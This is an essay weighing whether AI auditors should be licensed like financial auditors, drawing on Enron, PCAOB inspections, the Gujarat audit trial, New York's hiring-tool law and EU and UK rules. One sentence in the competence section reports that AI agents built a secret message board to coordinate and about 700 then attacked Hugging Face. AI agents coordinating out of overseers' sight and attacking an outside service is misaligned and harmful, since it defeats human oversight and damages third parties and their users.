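# Should AI auditors be a licensed profession with independence rules, like financial auditors?

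## How financial auditors are licensed, and who audits AI today

In an AI audit, an auditor checks an AI system, or the controls around it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditor might test whether a hiring tool rates equally qualified men and women the same, or whether a company that trains large AI models follows its own safety procedures. In most places, anyone may sell such a check and call it an audit. Financial auditing is much more restricted. Only registered accounting firms may audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, and the law limits what else they may sell to the companies they audit.

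Some argue that the state should reserve AI audits for accredited, independent auditors, as with financial audits, because people who rely on an audit can rarely repeat it and must trust the auditor. Others would leave the field open to consultancies, academics, nonprofits and companies' own staff. They doubt that anyone yet knows enough about auditing AI to write a licensing exam, and they worry that a closed profession would exclude the critics who have the least to gain from a favourable report.

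### Who audits AI

Companies that build or use AI test it internally and also hire outsiders. Consultancies and accounting firms sell reviews of how a company manages its AI. Certification bodies now check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Academics, journalists and advocacy groups also audit AI, often without a contract with the company, and may see little more than an ordinary user does.

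An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example how often it will help with a cyberattack. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion fixed in advance and reports whether the model meets it. However, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, count exploratory evaluations as audits too.

These auditors differ most in their tie to the company they audit. First-party auditors are the company's own staff, second-party auditors are contractors or business partners working for it, and third-party auditors have no stake in it beyond the audit. Authors disagree about which category a paid outside firm belongs in. Stein and colleagues instead classify auditors by who selects them, and they find a weakness in every arrangement. Internal auditors know the product and have direct access to it, but they serve private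 interests. Firms selected by the audited company can staff up quickly, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want the next contract. Government bodies answer to the public and can demand access, but they hire slowly and build up expertise only when the issue is prominent enough. These ratings apply to idealised types drawn from the general literature on auditing, so they describe incentives, not the measured performance of AI auditors.

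Arguments about who may audit also involve four credentials that people often confuse. A licence is state permission that a person must have to do the work, and the state normally grants it after a test of competence, as with a driving licence. Registration is entry on an official list. It may bring disclosures and rules of conduct, but nobody has to examine the applicant. California's registry of AI auditors is an example. Certification is a certifying body's statement that a person, product or management system meets a standard, like the organic label on a box of eggs. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. A firm that inspects organic farms, for example, needs accreditation before shoppers have much reason to believe its label.

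ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, said in Communications of the ACM that it sets an exam for auditors and will license qualified firms. Although ForHumanity calls this licensing, it is a form of certification, because ForHumanity is a private body and no law requires auditors to follow it.

### The parts of the financial model

Accountants use "assurance" to mean any service in which an independent party reaches a conclusion so that others can rely on a company's claims. The best-known example is the audit of company accounts. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, treats this audit as the obvious comparison for AI. The "licensing" of auditors is a loose term for at least seven arrangements.

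American states license individuals as certified public accountants. Candidates must pass a national exam and gain supervised experience, and a state board can take the licence away for misconduct. Audits involve two sets of standards. Accounting standards govern a company's accounts, such as when it may count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards govern the auditor's work, such as how much evidence the auditor needs that the sale took place. As NTIA explains, a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, recognises them as authoritative. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards for listed companies, subject to the SEC's approval.

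Independence rules limit the auditor's other dealings with the client. PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of finished audits. Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, though they often have to prove more than carelessness. Federal law also requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, which gives the profession its customers.

A government could adopt some of these parts for AI without the others. It could require companies to undergo audits without restricting who performs them, or inspect auditors without requiring them to pass an exam. But the licence depends on some of the other parts. An exam in financial auditing can test whether candidates know how to apply settled accounting standards, whereas somebody would have to agree on the criteria for AI audits before anyone could write an exam for AI auditors.

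### Enron, Andersen and the law of 2002

Most of these parts were already in place when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, employed licensed accountants who worked to published standards. But the profession largely policed itself, and auditors could sell a wide range of consulting to the companies they audited. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000, according to ForHumanity's article in Communications of the ACM. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, singled out the question of whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence.

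CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) describes an inquiry, commissioned by Enron's own board, which concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities, both in its audits and in its duty to warn the board about weak internal controls. An Andersen managing partner dismissed the inquiry as a self-review meant to shift blame from the company's leaders. He had a point, since Enron's side had paid for it, but other facts count against Andersen. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's internal standards group, challenged Enron's accounting for years, and Andersen took him off the account at Enron's request. Andersen had someone competent enough to see the trouble, but the client could get him moved, so Enron is much better evidence that auditors need protection from their clients than that they need a harder exam.

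A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences that August. It had employed 28,000 people, but almost nothing of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 prohibits a firm from auditing a listed company while also selling it any of eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and management functions. The PCAOB may add to this list. The firm may sell the company other services, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. ForHumanity paraphrases the law as saying that an auditor may receive no other benefit from the client, which is stricter than the text. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after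 five consecutive years, and FindLaw notes that the SEC's rules bar them from returning for another five. Under a cooling-off rule, a firm also may not audit a company if the chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

Congress required audit firms to rotate the partners on a company's audit. It ordered a study of mandatory rotation for whole firms but did not require it, so one firm can audit the same company for decades. Congress also moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to its audit committee, a group of independent board members who now hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work.

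Auditors still depend on the companies they audit for their fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took away the consulting fees that might tempt an auditor but left the audit fee, which in Enron's case alone was $25 million. The same Act funds the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, through a compulsory levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value. A company that makes up 1% of the total pays roughly 1% of the bill, and it can't withhold its share because it dislikes an inspector. Congress did not create a similar pool to pay the auditors themselves.

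The Act's biggest innovation was the PCAOB, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations. It can revoke a firm's registration or bar an individual from the field. The Act originally allowed fines of up to $15 million per violation for a firm whose misconduct was deliberate, reckless or repeatedly negligent.

### What inspectors find

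The PCAOB must publish the results of its inspections, which provide figures on the quality of financial audits. Its headline measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, based on inspections of 143 firms and parts of 780 audits.

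| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms auditing more than 100 companies | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms auditing 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which between them audit about 80% of the US market by value.

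These rates probably overstate how often audits in general go wrong, because inspectors choose audits largely by risk and only some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes that a deficiency does not mean the accounts were false. The auditor may have signed too early and still been right. But firms under the same licensing system, standards and inspectors had very different rates: 5% each at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO. A licence evidently sets a minimum standard, but much of the variation in quality is above that minimum. Audits of brokerage firms did even worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for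 Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The improvement is disputed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance alone. The recent trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The board also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, though it had given all four the same date a year earlier. The post's author suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove staff findings, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

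The calculation rules out luck, but the cause could still be a change in which audits the inspectors picked, or real improvement. The post's trend line also starts in 2022, a bad year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives a Big Four rate of 12% for 2020, so the rate had been low before. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the board was still working out what had produced the results.

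Part of the suspicion comes from the board's political position. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) counted 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, while fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9%, to $362.1 million, and Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut that awaits SEC approval. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls. An overseer of AI auditors that answered to a government department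 would face the same political risk, perhaps a greater one while AI policy is this unstable.

### The argument for a licensed profession

Several of the people and companies that NTIA consulted wanted to copy this system for AI, and among their proposals was an oversight board like the PCAOB that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. One of the warmest submissions came from PwC, which called financial reporting the "gold standard" and would stand to win a good deal of the new work. The motive does not make the proposal wrong. It rests on three premises, and it needs all of them:

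1. AI auditors need protection from the companies they audit.
2. An examining body can certify that an AI auditor is competent.
3. A public body should decide who may audit.

The first premise could be true even if the other two are false. A legislature could then ban conflicts of interest for anyone who performs an AI audit, licensed or not, just as bribery law applies to people in every trade. If the second premise is true but the third is false, private certificates might be enough, as long as buyers can tell a good certificate from a worthless one. The second premise also requires that candidates who pass an exam find more of the faults that matter than candidates who fail, not just that an exam is possible.

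The third premise is the most contested because it would bar other people from doing the work. If AI audits matter enough for the state to choose the auditors, they may also matter enough for the state to do some of the auditing itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing regimes and found that public bodies were most involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the checking was expensive. In aviation, officials help to write the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes work best, but for advanced AI they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private auditors under public oversight handle security, governance and tests that need only the model's outputs.

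## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

The first premise is that AI auditors need protection from the companies they audit. The company usually picks and pays the auditor, and it may have hired the same firm to help build the system, which would leave the auditor checking its own work. The company also controls what the auditor sees, so even an honest report can mislead readers if it covers only a small part of the system.

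Two sellers of software for screening job applicants ran into these problems when they commissioned audits. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), ORCAA reviewed the documentation of just one of HireVue's assessments and did not test its data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics gave its auditors much more access, letting them examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and they published their methods and results. But pymetrics paid for the audit and helped to frame its questions, and several pymetrics employees co-authored the paper.

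### Evidence from other industries

Raji and colleagues compared American audit systems in fields including company accounts, organic food, nursing homes and children's toys, and collected research on which features make audits reliable. The evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor is strong. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car, and they choose lenient inspectors when they can. They pay for the test whether or not they can choose the inspector, so the harm comes largely from the choice.

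Selling other services to the client also seems to lower the quality of audits. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy consulting from them later, and emissions testing stations with more repairs or services to sell passed more cars that should have failed. One study of experts' reports on takeover targets found no effect on quality. Overall, the research supports the kind of limit on consulting that Congress imposed on financial auditors after Enron.

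The case for making auditors rotate is weaker. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays also learns how the client works, and studies of compulsory rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results. An AI auditor might need a long time to understand how a large platform's data fit together, so frequent rotation could be expensive.

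Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the worst weakness in AI auditing. Every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. In AI, by contrast, the people with the fewest conflicts of interest tend to have the least access, and outsiders may face legal threats even for collecting their own information. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Rules about auditors' financial ties would not have helped those researchers, who had none to Facebook.

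### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

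These auditors already belonged to something close to a licensed profession. Team members needed relevant science or engineering degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000.

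The researchers put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

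Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings were false passes, meaning the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit but a repeat measurement showed it was above. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen it, so differences in skill between firms can't explain the result.

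The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), though this figure depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The whole reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that this happened because the regulator saved its severest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so truthful audits gave only those plants a strong reason to cut emissions.

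Because the researchers introduced the new rules together, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeating them achieves less if auditors need a reputation for leniency to find work.

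### What carries over to AI

The trial supports the first premise. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, a limit on tenure and the threat of losing their certificates, but they still misreported. Licensing alone could fail in the same way for AI auditors if companies still chose and paid them and nobody repeated their work.

Some AI audits would be easy to repeat. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same data, or rerun a fixed set of test questions on a model. But whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate is partly a matter of judgement, and two careful auditors could honestly disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might then reward the first for guessing the second's conclusion.

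Random assignment is also harder when auditors are scarce and specialised. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and several hundred fairly similar plants. In AI, only a few companies train the most capable models, and few evaluators can test them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to invest in learning a client's affairs, which would suit AI better than a new auditor every year.

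The central pool looks easier to copy. A levy like the one that funds the PCAOB could pay AI auditors. But the Gujarat pool used money raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether companies would accept paying for auditors they had not picked. The trial also relied on a regulator that punished plants for exceeding legal limits. Many AI audits have no legal limit to enforce, so a company can read a truthful report without acting on it.

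### An oversight board without a licence

Raji and colleagues propose having a regulator or an accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also propose an audit oversight board, citing the PCAOB as their main precedent. The board would set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors, and decide whether to require rotation or ban the sale of other services. It could also vet auditors for protected access to AI systems. Companies could provide this access without handing over their models. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software through an interface that lets companies run their own models.

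A national incident reporting system would let people file complaints about algorithms. Regulators could use these complaints to decide what to audit, which would take that choice away from the company. But complaints are a skewed guide to harm. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad streets to a city hotline, for example, and people can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know it was used on them. Raji and colleagues recognise the first problem and want the system to seek out minority views. They would also register every audit report in a database, where the public or vetted applicants could read at least a summary, so that a company could not hide an unfavourable report.

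They accept the first premise almost entirely but reject state licensing. They prefer accreditation through a professional organisation, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and they expect demand for AI audits to grow quickly. They also found mixed evidence on whether licensing improves quality, with several studies showing no meaningful effect when states tightened or loosened the requirements for accountants. They want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups.

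Many people in the field have little enthusiasm even for accreditation. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, including Raji and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. It surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders of the field. Of those surveyed, 95% wanted compulsory audits and 82% wanted compulsory disclosure of at least some results. But formal accreditation of auditors ranked among the bottom three of 13 possible regulations, and 75 respondents put it last.

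Most of the 152 respondents were American or European, and only 56 had worked on an audit themselves. People in the business unsurprisingly favour compulsory audits. Their lack of enthusiasm for accreditation is more informative, because a closed profession could protect established auditors from competition, though some of them may simply fear being shut out.

The auditors complained mostly about a lack of power. In the survey, 65% lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. Half or more of the outside auditors, hired and unhired, lacked data or technical access they needed, while no internal auditor reported this problem. The groups were small, but the gap is wide. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors to link to their methods, seven provided documentation and four linked to results.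 Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing these.

The study recommends requiring independent audits against clear standards, telling people when an algorithm is judging them, and disclosing key findings. It also calls for systems for reporting harm, audits that involve the people most at risk, and some formal evaluation of auditors. It suggests accreditation only as an option to consider, because accreditation might exclude community groups and investigative journalists.

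### New York's law on hiring tools

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Its rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They rule out anyone who:

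- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the tool's vendor or with an employer that wants to use it
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit

The definition deals well with auditors who would be checking their own work, but it leaves the company free to choose its auditor and does not mention the audit fee, a limit on the auditor's tenure or any qualification. In the city's own example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor the data.

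The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex, ethnic group and combination of the two the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". A biased auditor could still influence the results, because auditors may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, with 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. The auditor could omit this ratio, even though it is the lowest in the table and the only one below 0.8, which generally counts as evidence of discrimination under federal guidelines. There is a good statistical reason for the exception, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the company may have picked the auditor who decides whether to use it.

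*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and that employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can say that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than anything else, and outsiders can't easily check.

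In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent only three to the right place. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

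Because so few audits became public, it is hard to tell from New York's experience whether its definition of independence is strict enough. That experience does suggest that a regulator which waits for complaints will miss most problems with hiring tools. The fines may not deter large employers much either. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts separately.

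### Europe's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The audit covers all their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess the risks that their algorithms create. The Act's independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same organisation may audit a platform under the Act for no more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired consultancies, including the Big Four, as second-party auditors, so by its definition even an audit that satisfies Article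 37 is not a third-party audit.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect the Big Four to benefit from algorithmic audits. After the first draft of its detailed rules for these audits, the EU added a sentence stating that conflict-of-interest provisions should not exclude firms that audit the same company's accounts. Terzis and colleagues ask whether PwC or Ernst & Young would hesitate before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's algorithms. A firm with both contracts would have more to lose. Subcontractors face similar pressure, because a specialist who tests an algorithm for a large auditor may depend on that auditor for future work.

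The platform also proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance, and an auditor who wants to suggest better ones can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. If the auditor can't audit something, Article 37 lets it leave that part out and explain why. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this provision to avoid the hardest questions, such as a platform's effects on society. Admitting a gap is better than making up a conclusion, but it helps only if regulators follow up.

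Companies objected instead to the requirement that audits give "reasonable assurance", the level of confidence that auditors give on company accounts. Google warned that different auditors would apply this standard inconsistently in such a new field, and Booking.com argued that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative matters. Both companies would benefit from a lower standard, but they have a point, because even an auditor with no conflict of interest can't say with confidence whether a platform has met a vague duty.

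Terzis and colleagues were predicting in 2024 what the incentives would do, so their paper is not evidence about the quality of the audits that followed. Some of their remedies would take little extra work. Auditors already have to attach their contracts with the platform to the final report, despite objections from companies including Google, and regulators could also make them list any documents the platform refused to hand over. Britain's Online Safety Act goes further by giving Ofcom, the communications regulator, a say in who is selected. Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform or approve the platform's own candidate, although it expects to use this power mainly in more serious cases.

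### Audit-washing

A weak audit may be worse than none if it gives a company credibility it hasn't earned, a problem critics call audit-washing. Clearview AI, which built its face recognition service on photographs gathered online, advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did nothing to address the legal and ethical complaints about where the photographs came from.

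Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that making audits compulsory might attract a rush of disingenuous businesses offering easy audits. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's chief executive, worried instead that the law would define an audit too narrowly.

The usual reply is that audit-washing is a reason for stricter rules, and that without audits the public would have only the company's word. This is convincing when the problem is a conflict of interest or a secret report. A regulator could have chosen HireVue's auditor, widened the scope and published the findings. The reply is less convincing when the audit tests the wrong thing. A fully independent auditor could have tested Clearview's accuracy and reached the same figure, and that independence would have made the advertisement more persuasive. Independence rules would also have to include control over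 the audit's scope and require auditors to state prominently what they did not examine.

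## Competence: what an AI auditor could be examined on

An independent auditor can still test the wrong thing or do the tests badly. The second premise in the case for licensing is that an examining body can certify an auditor's competence. An exam for financial auditors can cover a large body of settled rules, but AI auditors have only a few settled areas and disagree about much of the rest.

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards or train auditors. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditing AI takes technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk. But they named very different methods and even defined "evaluation" differently.

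They also doubted that one person could master all three subjects, and preferred teams of specialists. That fits poorly with a licensing system built around individual exams. The state could license firms that employ the right mix of specialists, or examine specialists separately and trust the firm to combine their work. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different skills, such as technical testing, risk management or law.

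The knowledge an auditor needs also depends on the system. Methods for checking older predictive tools, such as those that score loan applicants, are reasonably well established. Generative models are harder to check because the same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in wording can alter the answer. One interviewee estimated that 80% of the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, don't overlap with those for existing generative models.

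New problems can appear faster than examiners can revise a syllabus. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents built a secret message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An exam written two years earlier would hardly have covered how to check for that.

### Certifying the certifiers

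The most developed credential in the field is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which involves three organisations. A company sets up an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern its AI. A certification body then audits that system and issues the certificate. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

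A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certification bodies and includes requirements for the competence of their staff. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published it in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria for assessing certifiers. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. IEC (2025), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, classes certification as third-party work, although the company normally chooses and pays its certifier.

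The accounting firm KPMG Australia holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard*. Suppose the firm used a language model to summarise its clients' contracts. A client could learn from the certificate that an outside auditor had found someone responsible for the model and a working procedure for assessing its risks. The certificate would not show how often the model leaves out a penalty clause, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. The firm could measure a high error rate, record it, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

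Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed made this complaint. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Others found the standard so general that two certifiers in the same industry might read it differently.

There is a reasonable case for assessing a company's procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A test result may no longer hold once the company changes its model, whereas a good procedure for testing models applies to the next one too. But this assumes that good procedures lead to safe models, which is less likely when a company does the minimum. A certifier's auditor could sit an exam on the standard today, and passing it would show skill at auditing management systems. Testing a model is a different job, which BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells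 separately as a service that checks algorithms, models and datasets.

BSI also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors when it published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, Accountancy Age reported. BSI sells standards and audits, which gave it a commercial interest in the warning. But hundreds of British firms now offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves, so customers have reason to want a way to tell them apart.

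### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives outside checkers a formal role, but a smaller one than people often assume. These checkers, called notified bodies, are organisations that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU law before they go on sale. Under the Act as passed in 2024, each member state has a notifying authority that assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and informs the European Commission. A notified body must be independent of the companies whose systems it checks, and may not do consulting that conflicts with this work.

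The Act requires checks before sale only for systems it classes as high-risk. For most of these, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, does the checking.

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
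| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A company can therefore assess its own hiring tool for the European market, but an employer covered by New York City's law needs an independent auditor for the same tool. When a biometric system is intended for police or immigration authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

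The harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows them, the law presumes that it complies. For biometric systems, whether the company can avoid a check by an outside notified body also depends on these standards, so notified bodies have more work when a standard is missing.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. That month they published the first standard, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems, and were still working on the others. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

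The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The delay was partly due to late standards, but the European Commission's proposal for it also cited slow progress in designating the bodies that would carry out the checks. The Act's section on notified bodies had applied since August 2025, so the EU had rules for approving checkers before it had enough checkers or the standards they would apply.

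### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK has no general law requiring AI audits, but its government wants a profession of AI auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people. It found the quality of their services unclear. Some certificates for AI auditors existed, but buyers could not easily judge them, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued one.

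The government considered certifying audit methods, accrediting audit firms, and certifying or registering individual auditors. It decided that the market was not ready for the first two. Certifying a method such as a bias audit can be slow and expensive, makes the method harder to update, and could imply agreement on best practice where none exists. Accrediting firms requires standards, and there were too few. The government therefore chose to start with individuals, but thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature".

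But if auditors don't agree on how to do a bias audit, an examiner will struggle to decide which candidates do it well. The government plans to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, because these require less agreement, and to consider certificates or a register later. Auditing might come first because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

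An exam for AI auditors would have to cover a wide range of skills. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI and data science, found that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who review governance need leadership and strategy skills, while those who test models need deep technical knowledge. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

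In June 2026 the government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its other members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. By the end of that year it is supposed to produce:

- a description of the skills and knowledge that auditors need
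- a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process
- a list of the information that auditors need from companies
- recommendations on data standards and on recognition abroad
- recommendations on the profession's future, including whether to certify or register its members

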